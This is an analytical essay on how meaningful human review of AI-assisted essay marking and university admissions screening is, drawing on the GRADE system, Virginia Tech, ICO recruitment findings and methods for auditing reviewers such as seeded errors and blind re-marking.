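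Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough, calling it a key regulatory question. But she says that monitoring should cover the whole marking process, including how well the human and AI contributions work together. For a university, that means testing the lecturer and the tool together, in the order they will work in, because an accuracy figure for the tool alone doesn't show what the lecturer will overlook.

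The working paper is most favourable to AI that supports quality assurance, and says Ofqual particularly supports efforts to explore this use. In that role, the AI flags possible problems only after a person has marked the work. A poor tool would waste time with false alarms, but it wouldn't set anyone's mark.

### Who has to read the work

LSE and NCFE both require people to read students' work, but their rules protect different things. LSE's guidance says educators "should conduct the primary reading and assessment of student work, except in specific circumstances". It doesn't define those circumstances, though it separately allows automated marking of multiple-choice questions and similar formats. It also prohibits marks or feedback that an AI generates with little or no human involvement. LSE set these rules for a pilot year and excluded taught dissertations from the pilot.

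Another LSE rule may do more to ensure that lecturers judge the work before an AI does. Staff may not upload student work to an AI tool without explicit permission, and a tool that hasn't received the essay can't propose a mark for it. LSE adopted the rule to protect personal data, but it also steers lecturers towards using AI only to write up their notes.

For summative work that colleges and other centres mark themselves, NCFE's *Using AI with confidence* requires assessors to review every submission in full, though NCFE concedes that this may reduce the time saved. Centres must also tell assessors how to resolve a disagreement with the AI and whom to take it to. This helps because a marker who knows the procedure has less reason to defer to the AI just to finish the batch.

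NCFE, however, doesn't specify whether the assessor reads the work before or after seeing the AI's output. It requires her to review each submission "to confirm the accuracy and quality of AI-generated outputs", which suggests that she sees the output first. She could see the proposed 62, read the whole essay with that mark in mind, and still comply fully. NCFE also recommends tools that explain how their output fits the mark scheme, so that assessors can verify it. That recommendation calls for caution, because the Carnegie Mellon tutors accepted more wrong verdicts when GPT-4 gave its reasons.

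NCFE is therefore stricter about whether a person reads the work, while LSE is stricter about who reads it first. A university could combine the two for summative marking by requiring markers, without exception, to read the whole essay and record a provisional mark before opening any AI output.

### What AI assistance can add

Moule told Times Higher Education (*Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, 2026) that AI may be useful for more than saving time, because it could let academics give richer, more detailed and more timely feedback for the same effort. He wants a clear separation of roles, with humans doing the work that needs the most expertise and AI doing slow, routine tasks.

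The benefit is easiest to see in formative work. Jisc's *Formative First* points out that students can use quick feedback while they are still learning the material, but comments that arrive weeks later may be too late. A tool that follows a rubric also covers each criterion for every student, which a tired lecturer might not. Some institutions in the pilot used the time they saved to set extra formative exercises. In the invented case, notes-first marking saves 9 hours and 20 minutes on 80 essays, enough for the lecturer to comment on 31 drafts at 18 minutes each. Those comments could help many students more than an earlier mark would.

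Consistency is a weaker argument. Several institutions found that running the same work through the AI twice could produce slightly different output. Jisc replies that educators also differ and that moderation already smooths out such differences. That is a fair reply about random variation, but moderators who read only a sample may not notice when marks are bunched together.

Markers can also lose their own skills when they hand work to AI. Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Surrey, says in Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* that academics could lose "the craft of feedback". Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of reducing human marking. A lecturer who judges every essay and lets the AI write up her notes keeps most of her practice in judging, but one who only scans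 proposed marks gradually loses the skill she needs to review them.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* is the best evidence here that teachers can use AI feedback and keep the final decision. It describes a seven-week pilot of the Colleague AI platform in Washington State, with two weeks focused on grading. Nineteen teachers tested the grading tool, and students in 33 classrooms submitted 936 pieces of work. In the median classroom, the AI graded 92% of the submissions. Teachers described its comments as a useful first draft and said they made the final grading decisions themselves.

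They had good reason to. One teacher found that the tool had marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on a 10-point assessment. Another said it took off points for things that weren't in the rubric. Of the 13 teachers who completed the survey, 42% found the feedback not useful, with 24% calling it vague or unhelpful and 18% calling it incorrect or misleading. (The percentages are weighted, and 18% of 13 is only two or three people.) One maths teacher said the tool saved time only if its comments matched how the teacher would have responded, because otherwise the work had to be redone.

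The researchers relied on platform logs and what teachers told them, and didn't observe anyone reviewing. Two of the seven researchers work for a company, Hensun Innovation. Still, the teachers evidently caught the faults they describe, so their accounts are credible on that point.

When a science teacher asked her class whether the AI could grade everything, they all said no, because they wanted her to see their jokes and emotions. But they liked the idea of using it to check their work before submitting. The platform allowed something similar for formative tasks, where teachers could let students read the AI's feedback and resubmit before the teacher had reviewed the feedback. Those teachers still controlled the grade, but by the time they did their review, a student could already have rewritten a sound paragraph on the AI's advice.

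## The admissions adviser and the unexplained recommendation

The admissions adviser enters the process even later than those teachers did. By the time she opens one of her 120 applications, software has extracted data from the applicant's documents, calculated a score and set the file's position in her queue. Her screen shows only "reject, 41/100", though a mistake at any of these stages can decide the outcome before she looks.

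### One application from upload to decision

Suppose a master's applicant who studied abroad uploads a two-page transcript, a personal statement and two references. A program extracts his grades and converts them to the university's scale, but it reads only the first page and records his final-year average as missing.

The model then scores him without his final-year average. His score of 41 corresponds to a weighted total, z, of −0.36. If the average would have added 0.5 to z, z would have been 0.14 and his score 53. With a cut-off of 50, he would have passed if the page had been read. Software sorts the day's files by score, and his ends up 90th out of 120.

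The adviser can open the transcript and see both pages, but nothing shows her that the model used only one. In practice, the applicant's case is settled once the software has ranked him. She can change the outcome only if she opens a low-ranked file, judges it to be stronger than its score suggests, and trusts her own view over a number she can't examine.

Colleges already use AI to prepare files for admissions readers. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*, Syracuse announced in November 2026 that AI would "conduct the first review" of transcripts. The AI converts grades to a uniform scale, gathers information about the applicant's school and drafts a short summary. Staff still review every application and make every decision. The University of Pennsylvania, which limits AI to administrative tasks, has staff check the results before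 they affect an applicant's file. This is the right time to catch a missing page, because nobody has yet seen a score based on the mistake.

Summaries are harder to check. Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that Stony Brook University in New York has been testing AI that summarizes essays and reference letters and points out things an admissions officer should consider, such as an illness or a parent's death. This could help a reader who might otherwise miss the illness in a long file. But if the summary omits it, a reader who relies on the summary has no reason to look for it.

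### Why a low rank can matter as much as a rejection

Now suppose the adviser's software never displayed "reject" and only sorted the files, best first. She spends four minutes on each of the first 60, which takes 240 of her 360 minutes and leaves two minutes each for the other 60. The lower-ranked applicants get half as much attention, although nobody chose to treat them differently. The university could truthfully say that its AI rejects nobody, but if the course fills up as she works, the last files may get no real consideration.

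Some systems rank files by the AI's level of certainty. iTnews' *Edith Cowan University is building AI into its admissions process* reports that the Australian university, which handles about 70,000 applications a year, is building a system that checks documents against course requirements and explains its recommendation. The system sends uncertain or complex cases to an experienced assessor, and the university eventually wants it to make some offers automatically. Referring uncertain cases to assessors is a sensible use of scarce expertise if the system can identify those cases, but a model that treats a missing grade as an ordinary value may give a wrong score without marking the file as doubtful.

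Any office with thousands of applications has to order them somehow, and the older methods had faults too. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims point out that US admissions offices have long used standardised test scores to divide large pools into manageable groups for review, and that both the scores and the decision to take a test can introduce bias. They explored machine learning as a replacement because it can use more of each application. A university can defend ranking on those grounds, but it still has to decide how much attention to give the applicants at the bottom.

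### GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin

The computer science department in Texas made that decision explicitly. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe how they built the department's graduate admissions model, GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator), and how reviewers used it. The department had given every file at least two full reviews since the early 1990s, when it received about 200 PhD applications a year. That number had since almost tripled, and the old process would have taken an estimated 700 hours of faculty time.

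The developers trained GRADE on 1,467 applications submitted between 2009 and 2012 and the committee's decision on each. They turned every file into 427 numbers, but their training method penalised complexity, so the finished model used only 58 of them. The strongest predictors included the applicant's undergraduate grades, the quantitative score on the GRE (a standard test for graduate entry) and the past success of applicants from the same institution. The developers reduced the reference letters to patterns of word use. They left out the statement of purpose, in which applicants describe their background and interests, because including it didn't improve the predictions.

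Reviewers saw a score from 0 to 5 and the applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes. To find these, GRADE replaced one attribute at a time with the values other applicants had, and compared the results:

strength = p(actual file) − average p(same file with other applicants' values)

If an applicant's probability was 0.41, but averaged 0.52 when GRADE replaced his institution with those of other applicants, his institution's strength was −0.11. The department also told reviewers what the model left out, including publications, awards, the standing of the letter writers and the applicant's undergraduate subject. The Texas reviewers therefore knew far more about a score than the invented adviser does.

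In 2013, GRADE divided 588 new applications into three groups.

| Group | GRADE score | Applications | What the department required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely admits | Above 4.4 | 27 | A check |
| Possible admits | Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | 148 | A full review |
| Likely rejects | 3.83 or below | 413 | A check |

In a check, the reviewer looked for useful information that the model lacked. If she agreed with GRADE, she didn't have to enter a score. If she disagreed, she had to do a full review and enter her own. Full reviews took about 20 minutes on average and checks about a fifth of that, so disagreeing took her about 16 minutes longer than agreeing.

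Reviewers still gave 226 of the 588 files a full review and only checked the other 362. The middle group accounts for 148 of the full reviews, so about 78 of the 440 files with very high or low scores also got one. Some of them probably did because they were close to the final cut-off, not because a reviewer disagreed with GRADE. Waters and Miikkulainen don't report how many of these applicants the department admitted, which would have been the best evidence that a check could get a low-scoring applicant admitted.

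### The time saved and the accuracy of the score

Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that GRADE cut reviewing time by "at least 74%", from 549 hours to 145. The lower figure matches 362 full reviews at 20 minutes each and the same number of checks at 4 minutes each, which come to almost 145 hours. It excludes 150 further reviews by committee members who ignored the chair's instructions, because these reviews were considered unnecessary and changed no outcome. At 20 minutes each, they would add 50 hours and reduce the saving to about 64%. The 549-hour figure also seems to be based on an estimate that full reviews used to take about a third longer. For these reasons 74% is not a minimum, although the saving was large in any case.

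GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's 2013 decisions correctly. The committee admitted only 92 applicants, so predicting that everyone would be rejected would have been correct 84.4% of the time, as Waters and Miikkulainen acknowledge. They put more weight on the finding that GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections.

However, "false" here means that the committee admitted the applicant, and in 2013 the committee was using GRADE. A low score led to a short check, and if the reviewer accepted the score, rejection became more likely. That rejection then counted as a correct prediction. The evaluation also counted a score that a reviewer accepted in a check as the reviewer's own. The 2012 season was a cleaner test because reviewers didn't see GRADE's output, but the detailed results come from 2013. Later models trained on decisions made with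 GRADE could have the same problem.

The biggest disagreements between GRADE and human reviewers were over low-scoring applicants. GRADE scored some files between 1 and 2 that people rated between 2 and 4, perhaps because the model couldn't take publications into account. Many of these applicants would have been rejected anyway, but the model's largest errors were in the files for which the department required only a four-minute check.

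### The defence, the criticism and the withdrawal

GRADE attracted little public attention until its creators gave a talk to the University of Maryland's physics department in December 2020. Yasmeen Musthafa, a physics PhD student in California, had criticised it on Twitter the day before. During the talk, the Texas department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out because such systems could encode bias. A spokesperson later said that the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because it had become hard to maintain. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports both explanations.

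The university's defence was still that a faculty member looked at every application, though sometimes only one did, according to Inside Higher Ed. Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland physics department, didn't find this safeguard convincing. He argued that if you give someone a file and say the algorithm was against the applicant, "that will inevitably bias the way you look at it". The developers' own account supports part of his objection. For most applicants, the reviewer already knew the score and had been told that a short check would do.

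Musthafa was particularly troubled that GRADE ignored personal statements, which can give marginalised applicants a chance to explain themselves. The developers' list of what reviewers should look for includes publications, awards and unusual institutions, but not the statement. A reviewer could follow the instructions and reject an applicant without reading the statement at all.

### Bias in the scores

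Risto Miikkulainen, who developed GRADE with Austin Waters, replied that it was not biased against race or gender as far as they could measure. When they gave the model applicants' gender and ethnicity, it assigned both a weight of zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training method pushed the weight of any feature that added little to the predictions towards zero, and gender adds little if grades, institutions and reference letters already carry the same information. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that the model might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that referees tend to describe women in different terms from men. Manish Raghavan, then researching algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared scores across demographic groups. Applicants would have learned much more from that comparison than from the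 zero weights.

Human readers are biased too, so replacing a biased score with human judgment doesn't necessarily make a decision fair. Basken, in *Using AI in admissions 'more equitable and transparent'*, reports on a more favourable study co-led by the psychologist Angela Duckworth. She was cautious about it, and said that grades, activities, references and essays all have flaws that admissions officers must recognise and manage. In 2021, AJ Alvero and colleagues analysed 60,000 applications to the University of California and found that the essays' content and style were more strongly related to family income than SAT scores were. A model that rewards the style of previously successful essays could therefore favour richer applicants even if it has no data on their parents' income.

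A score can also lose its value when applicants change how they write. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used AI to rate the grammar and style of application essays, and received many complaints when its student newspaper reported this in January 2025. It has since dropped the automatic scores. According to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026), a spokesperson said that widespread AI-assisted writing had made the ratings less useful. Testing the model on older essays would not have revealed this, so a university has to recheck the scores in each admissions cycle, both overall and for different groups of applicants.

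### What the ICO found in recruitment

Rolston was predicting how reviewers would treat a low score. The closest recent evidence comes from employers, who also use software to score large numbers of applicants. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions, although most of them believed their tools only supported human decisions.

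The difference lay in how managers treated low scorers. Employers generally required managers to review the scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who went forward, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, she has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, which therefore count as solely automated, even though the successful candidates got a human decision.

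The ICO contrasts her with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, along with other material such as CVs, before deciding. It acknowledges that such a thorough review is hard to reconcile with the reason employers buy these tools. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a tension between efficiency and meaningful involvement that was most noticeable when employers were rejecting candidates.

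The adviser's review could go wrong in much the same way. She too has many files, sees a score first, and can reject an applicant with one click. The Texas case shows that this can happen at a university, although there the short look at low scorers was official policy rather than a lapse by busy managers.

The ICO's findings are a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is in admissions. The ICO didn't count how often managers skipped low scorers, and it didn't examine outcomes or harm. The employers volunteered, and the exercise was not an audit. Recruiters also usually set the weights behind a "fit" score themselves, for qualities such as adaptability, so they have some idea of what raises it. The weights in the adviser's model came from past decisions. Employers may also reject a much larger share of applicants than universities do. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives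 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. That employer loses very little by ignoring the red candidates, whereas a university with places to fill has more reason to look for good applicants who scored low.

### Virginia Tech's separate scores

Virginia Tech's essay reader avoids the most obvious problem with GRADE, because a person scores every essay. The university received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, and each applicant writes four short-answer essays. Two people used to score each essay, but since the 2025–26 cycle, one person and one AI model have done so. If their scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). Under the old system, a third person read the essay only if the first two differed by more than four points.

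Virginia Tech (2025) describes the AI's role as confirming the human reader's score, which implies that the reader doesn't need to see the AI's score first. Keeping it hidden is essential to the design, because readers who saw it could avoid disagreements by staying within two points of it. As long as the reader and the AI score separately, a wrong AI score can at worst bring in another person, and can't push an application to the bottom of a pile that nobody reads properly.

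Agreement between the two scores is still weak evidence that either is right. The model learned from past essays and the scoring rubric, so if earlier readers gave too much credit for polished prose, the model and the current readers may both do the same. Agreement would be even more likely if the model's scores were bunched together, as the AI marks for university essays were. A program that gave every essay 8 out of 12 without reading it would be within two points of any human score from 6 to 10. An essay would go to a second reader only if the first had found it unusually good or bad.

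Virginia Tech's FAQs don't give the share of essays on which the AI and human scores differ by more than two points. That figure would help show whether the AI is acting as a check at all, and it also affects the time saved. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment, told Gecker that the university saves at least 8,000 hours, based on an average of two minutes per essay. At that speed, reading four essays from each of 57,622 applicants takes about 7,700 hours. If one essay in ten went to a second person, the university would lose about 770 of those hours.

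A university in Ontario is trying a similar arrangement for courses where many applicants have nearly identical grades. Alumni volunteers score application forms against a rubric without seeing who wrote them, and this year an AI is to assess the forms independently, according to Tech Newsday's *Ontario university uses AI and alumni to review competitive applications*. Removing names protects applicants from some of the readers' biases, but not from biases prompted by what applicants write.

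### What the adviser can check in three minutes

The adviser has much less time than many admissions readers. The director of undergraduate admissions at the University of Michigan's business school says in Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays* that each application takes half an hour. At that pace, the adviser would finish 12 of her 120 files in six hours. The comparison isn't exact, because the Michigan school asks for essays and a portfolio. The university as a whole spends $500,000 a year on 125 to 150 part-time readers.

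If the applicant whose second transcript page went unread wrote a 600-word personal statement, the adviser needs almost two and a half minutes to read it, which leaves about half a minute for the transcript and both references. She could instead skip the statement, spend a minute on the transcript and a minute and a half on the references, and have 30 seconds to decide. She may well then notice that his final-year grades are good.

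She has then learned something about the applicant, but she can't tell from the score of 41 whether the model read his grades correctly, how much weight it gave them, or how close he is to the cut-off. When her impression conflicts with the score, she can't tell whether she or the model missed something. She might reasonably assume that the model had found a weakness in the part of the file she skipped.

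### What a better screen would change

If the screen showed her the main factors behind the score ("lowered by academic record and previous institution, raised by references"), it would help her spot a factor that shouldn't count, or one that counts too much. It would not reveal the missing page. The model scored him without his final-year average, so the screen would correctly show that his academic record lowered the score, which would seem a good reason to reject him. Like the written reasons in the Carnegie Mellon experiment, a list of factors could make her more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

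A note saying "final-year average not found" would be far more useful. She could open the transcript and find the average on page two in well under a minute, without having to understand the model or argue against its score. If the system let her enter the average and recalculate, the score would rise to 53, and she could use the rest of her three minutes to read his references.

The screen could also warn her about the model's known weak spots, such as how it handles an applicant's previous institution. When GRADE had no record of an applicant's university, it used the average admission rate for universities with only one or two past applicants. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but the average isn't based on any information about the university in question. If the adviser's model works the same way, the warning might read "no past applicants from this institution, score less reliable".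 She would then know to judge his record herself and disregard the part of the score that depends on where he studied.

Developers can only warn about weaknesses they have looked for. They could find some by comparing the model's scores with judgements from readers who hadn't seen those scores, especially for low-scoring applicants and for groups with few past applications. The warnings also have to be selective. If 100 of the 120 files carried a warning, the adviser would soon stop reading the warnings.

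### Twelve minutes for borderline files

The university could instead give her more time for borderline files. But if she spends twelve minutes on each and still has only six hours, she will have less time for the other applicants.

| Borderline files | Time they take at 12 minutes each | Time left for each other file | Extra time needed to keep 3 minutes for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours | 2 min 11 s | 1 h 30 min |
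| 20 | 4 hours | 1 min 12 s | 3 hours |
| 30 | 6 hours | None | 4 h 30 min |

If 20 files are borderline, she needs nine hours, spread over more than one day or shared with a colleague. Without that time, reviewing those 20 more carefully leaves little more than a minute for each of the other 100, whereas even the bottom group in Texas got about four minutes.

If "borderline" means a score between 40 and 60, the applicant with 41 now gets a proper reading. In twelve minutes the adviser can read his statement, both references and the whole transcript, and write down a provisional outcome before she sees the score, as in notes-first marking.

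But he gets those twelve minutes only because the mistake was small. If the program had failed to read either page, he might have scored 15 and stayed in the short queue, where the adviser would have had even less time to find out why. A university that uses borderline scores to allocate time should also send her every file with important data missing, whatever its score, and a few low-scoring files chosen at random.

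## How to tell a real review from a tick-box one

Reading a few low-scoring files carefully would also show the adviser's university how often her quick reviews go wrong. The university can't learn this from her log, which shows 120 completed reviews whether or not she read the files. A university can check the quality of such reviews in several ways, and the checks that take the least effort are the easiest to misread.

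### Time per item

The review screen can record how long each item stays open. A very short time is strong evidence that no review took place. A marker who releases feedback on a 2,000-word essay after 40 seconds can't have read the essay in that time, although she may have read it on paper beforehand and opened the screen only to press "release". A long time proves much less, since she may have been away from her desk or left the essay open because she knew a manager was watching the timings.

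A median review time can hide very short reviews. If a marker spends 15 minutes on each of 50 essays and 20 seconds on each of the other 30, her median is still 15 minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, proposes comparing the median review time with the time available, but it would be better to count the essays she released faster than anyone could read them.

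The log can also show whether she saved a provisional mark before opening the AI's draft, which the same paper recommends tracking. She could get round this check by typing 62 for every essay, though someone looking at the saved marks would soon notice.

### Override rate and the errors that remain

A reviewer who almost never changes anything looks suspicious. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan notes that European and British regulators have warned against agreeing with an algorithm too often, because the decisions may then count as solely automated. But the number of changes means little unless someone knows how many were needed. The number of errors that reach students is

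errors released = N × e × (1 − d)

where N is the number of outputs, e is the share that are wrong and d is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct.

Suppose a department uses AI to mark 400 essays and 10% of the outputs, or 40, are wrong. The reviewers change 3% of all outputs, or 12. Even if every change corrected an error, they caught only 30% of the errors and missed the other 28. If only 3% of the outputs had been wrong, the same 12 changes could have corrected every error.

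| Share of outputs that are wrong (e) | Wrong outputs among 400 | Highest possible detection rate with 12 changes | Fewest errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 | 100% | 0 |
| 5% | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 10% | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| 20% | 80 | 15% | 68 |

These detection rates are best cases. The reviewers might instead have changed 12 correct outputs and missed every wrong one. Detection would then be zero in every row, and the reviewers would have added errors that the formula leaves out. Without an independent estimate of e, a 3% override rate could come from an excellent review or a useless one.

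The estimate also depends on what the department counts as wrong. It could count a mark as wrong if it falls in a different class from the human mark. By that definition, e was 37% for the Cambridge essays in the OpRaise study, and changing 3% of the outputs would correct at most one wrong mark in 12. If the department counts only false statements in the feedback, and they are as common as in the Munich statistics exam, the same changes could correct at most 43% of them. The department should choose its definition before it looks at the overrides.

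*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. Over 400 essays, that conclusion is almost certainly right, but one marker's batch may be too small to tell. If 3% of outputs are wrong and the errors occur independently, about one in 11 batches of 80 essays contains no errors, and a perfect reviewer would change nothing in it.

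A minimum override rate would be easy to game. A marker who has to change at least 5% of her 80 marks can turn four 62s into 63s. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the ICO expects organisations to log the number of overrides and the reasons for each. This makes token changes harder to pass off, because a colleague can check a reason such as "discusses night cleaners, p. 3".

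Reasons can also expose overrides that make decisions worse. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. He suggests checking overrides for racial disparities. In admissions, an adviser might override the AI's rejections only for applicants from schools she knows, so a reasonable override rate doesn't show that her overrides are fair.

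### Edits to the text

For feedback, software can measure how much of the AI's draft the marker changed. One common measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers often use it, along with message length, to study how doctors revise AI-drafted replies to patients. Like markers, these doctors check fluent text that will go out under their own names.

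The amount of editing is a poor guide to the number of errors corrected. In the congestion-charge essay, the marker could remove the worst error by deleting the sentence about the missing counter-argument. If she cut the feedback from 300 words to 150 to make it easier to read, she would change far more text but might leave the false sentence in. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors have to edit out unnecessary detail as well as errors.

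A simulation by Biro and colleagues shows that reviewers can edit an AI draft without correcting its errors. In the study, described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, but only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. So in at least a fifth of cases, a doctor changed a faulty draft without properly correcting its error.

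### Blind re-marking of a sample

To estimate e, someone has to mark a random sample of the essays without seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's mark, then compare the new marks with the AI's. Comparing the new marks with the released ones shows how many errors got through review. The great advantage of this method is that it measures errors the tool really made.

Some existing checks are less independent. Ofqual (2018) explains that examiners who mark exams on paper send a team leader one sample early on and another about halfway through. The examiners know which scripts they are sending and can take extra care with them, and the team leader reviews their existing marks. A university should choose its sample after the marker has finished and hide both earlier marks from the second reader.

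The second reader can also be wrong, and a gap of a few marks may be ordinary disagreement. Two people could mark each essay blind and then agree on a mark, which would give a more reliable standard but take twice the work.

Even with one reader, re-marking 40 of the 400 essays takes 10 hours at 15 minutes each. If four of those 40 AI outputs were wrong, the estimate of e would be 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 24%. Four errors are also far too few to estimate what share of errors the reviewers catch. To find 20 errors at that rate, the department would have to re-mark about 200 essays, which takes 50 hours.

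### Seeded errors

Planting known errors is a quicker way to estimate the detection rate. Most exam boards already do something similar when examiners mark on screen. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that senior examiners choose some students' answers, agree on a mark for each and mix these "seeds" at random into the live marking. If an examiner gives a seed a very different mark from the agreed one, the board may stop her from marking until it has retrained and rechecked her, and it may also correct her earlier marking.

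A department could test its review of AI outputs by giving reviewers an essay with a deliberately wrong output. It could use essays whose marks experienced readers have agreed on, and attach a false comment or a proposed mark that is 12 points too low. It should decide beforehand what counts as catching the error, such as deleting the false comment or moving the mark to within three points of the agreed one.

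Suppose reviewers catch 9 of 20 planted errors. Their estimated detection rate is 45%, but with so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23% to 68%. For the department with 40 wrong outputs, the best estimate is that 22 get through review, but the number could plausibly be between 13 and 31. If reviewers caught 45 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 35% and 55%.

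The result also depends on which errors the department plants. The nine errors caught might be eight of the ten comments that contradicted the mark and one of the ten false claims that something was missing from the essay. If most of the tool's real errors are false claims of that kind, reviewers catch far fewer than 45% of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, says that error detection depends partly on how easy the errors are to find. *For the record*, a review of AI-generated clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A fair test should therefore include some feedback that fails to mention a serious flaw in the essay.

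Planting too many errors could also distort the result. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review warns against applying these results directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Markers who saw wrong outputs as often as these radiologists did might become more watchful than usual, so a department that wants to know how they normally perform should plant few errors.

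A marker could do well on the test by distrusting everything. If she raised every mark by 12, she would catch every planted mark that was 12 too low and spoil most of the others. The department should plant some correct outputs too and count how often she changes them.

### Testing staff without harming students

A university should tell its staff about the tests before they start, because secret tests can feel like traps. Ofqual similarly describes seeding publicly, so examiners can know that it happens without knowing which answers are seeds. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful, though as an option to consider, not something it expects.

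The results should be used mainly to judge the arrangement, because they are weak evidence about any one person. If ten markers each get two planted errors, the department has the 20 it needs, but a marker who catches half of all errors will miss both of hers a quarter of the time. Missing both would therefore be a poor reason to discipline her. Checking 20 planted files at three minutes each would also take one of the adviser's six hours, so the university should reduce her real caseload to match.

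No planted error should reach a student. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes a simple safeguard that exam boards use. The mark that senior examiners agreed beforehand counts towards the candidate's result, and the tested examiner's mark doesn't. A university could use anonymised essays from earlier years and have the software block the planted feedback even if the marker approves it. If the university relied on the marker to stop the feedback, a student would be harmed whenever she missed the error. Admissions tests should use invented or past applications, because a false score on a live one could lead staff to give the applicant less attention, even if someone corrected it later.

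### Interviews and observation

A detection rate of 45% doesn't explain why reviewers missed the rest. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call for surveys of how often people override AI and for researchers to observe their everyday work. If the adviser never opens a reference unless the score is above 35, or her manager asks her to justify every override, she could quickly tell an interviewer, but no log would record it.

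However, reviewers can't report errors they never noticed. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 75% of the doctors considered the AI drafts safe, but all but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Reviewers may also describe the official procedure instead of what they do, especially if a manager is asking. Someone from outside the department could give a marker an essay she recently marked, without the AI's feedback, and ask her to justify the mark she released. If she struggles even after rereading the essay, she probably never formed a view of her own.

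### Green's argument that oversight protects bad tools

Better measurement would address only part of Green's criticism. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He concluded that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because reviewers are bad at judging which outputs to override.

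He then argues that such policies can do harm by making a poor tool seem acceptable. When critics question an algorithm's accuracy, an agency can answer that a person makes the final decision. Having a person decide also lets the agency describe the tool differently to suit the occasion. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that informs decisions about support for job seekers, but called it merely a "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

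Green thinks the agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs many overrides. The error formula supports this view. In the department with 400 essays, raising the detection rate from 30% to 80% would cut the errors released from 28 to 8. Reducing the share of wrong outputs from 10% to 2% would also leave 8, even without any review.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which doesn't involve removing the reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Ideally, this evidence would come from experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject the plan. At a university, an academic board with student members could make that decision. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring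 how staff used the tool.

Green would leave a decision entirely to people if it requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy. Marking essays with the marker's tool, which bunches marks, seems to meet both conditions. AI marking would be easier to justify for physics questions with definite answers, because they need less discretion and AI marks them much better.

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions an American child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of such notes can probably check them against what the speaker said, much as a marker can check the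 AI's feedback against her own notes.

Wilson and colleagues share Green's suspicion. They use "humanwashing" for claims that a human is in the loop when that person has no evident effect. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. But combining them helped where the AI was no better than the people, and also brought gains in tasks that involved creating something. These findings give some support to having lecturers judge essays and AI write up the feedback.

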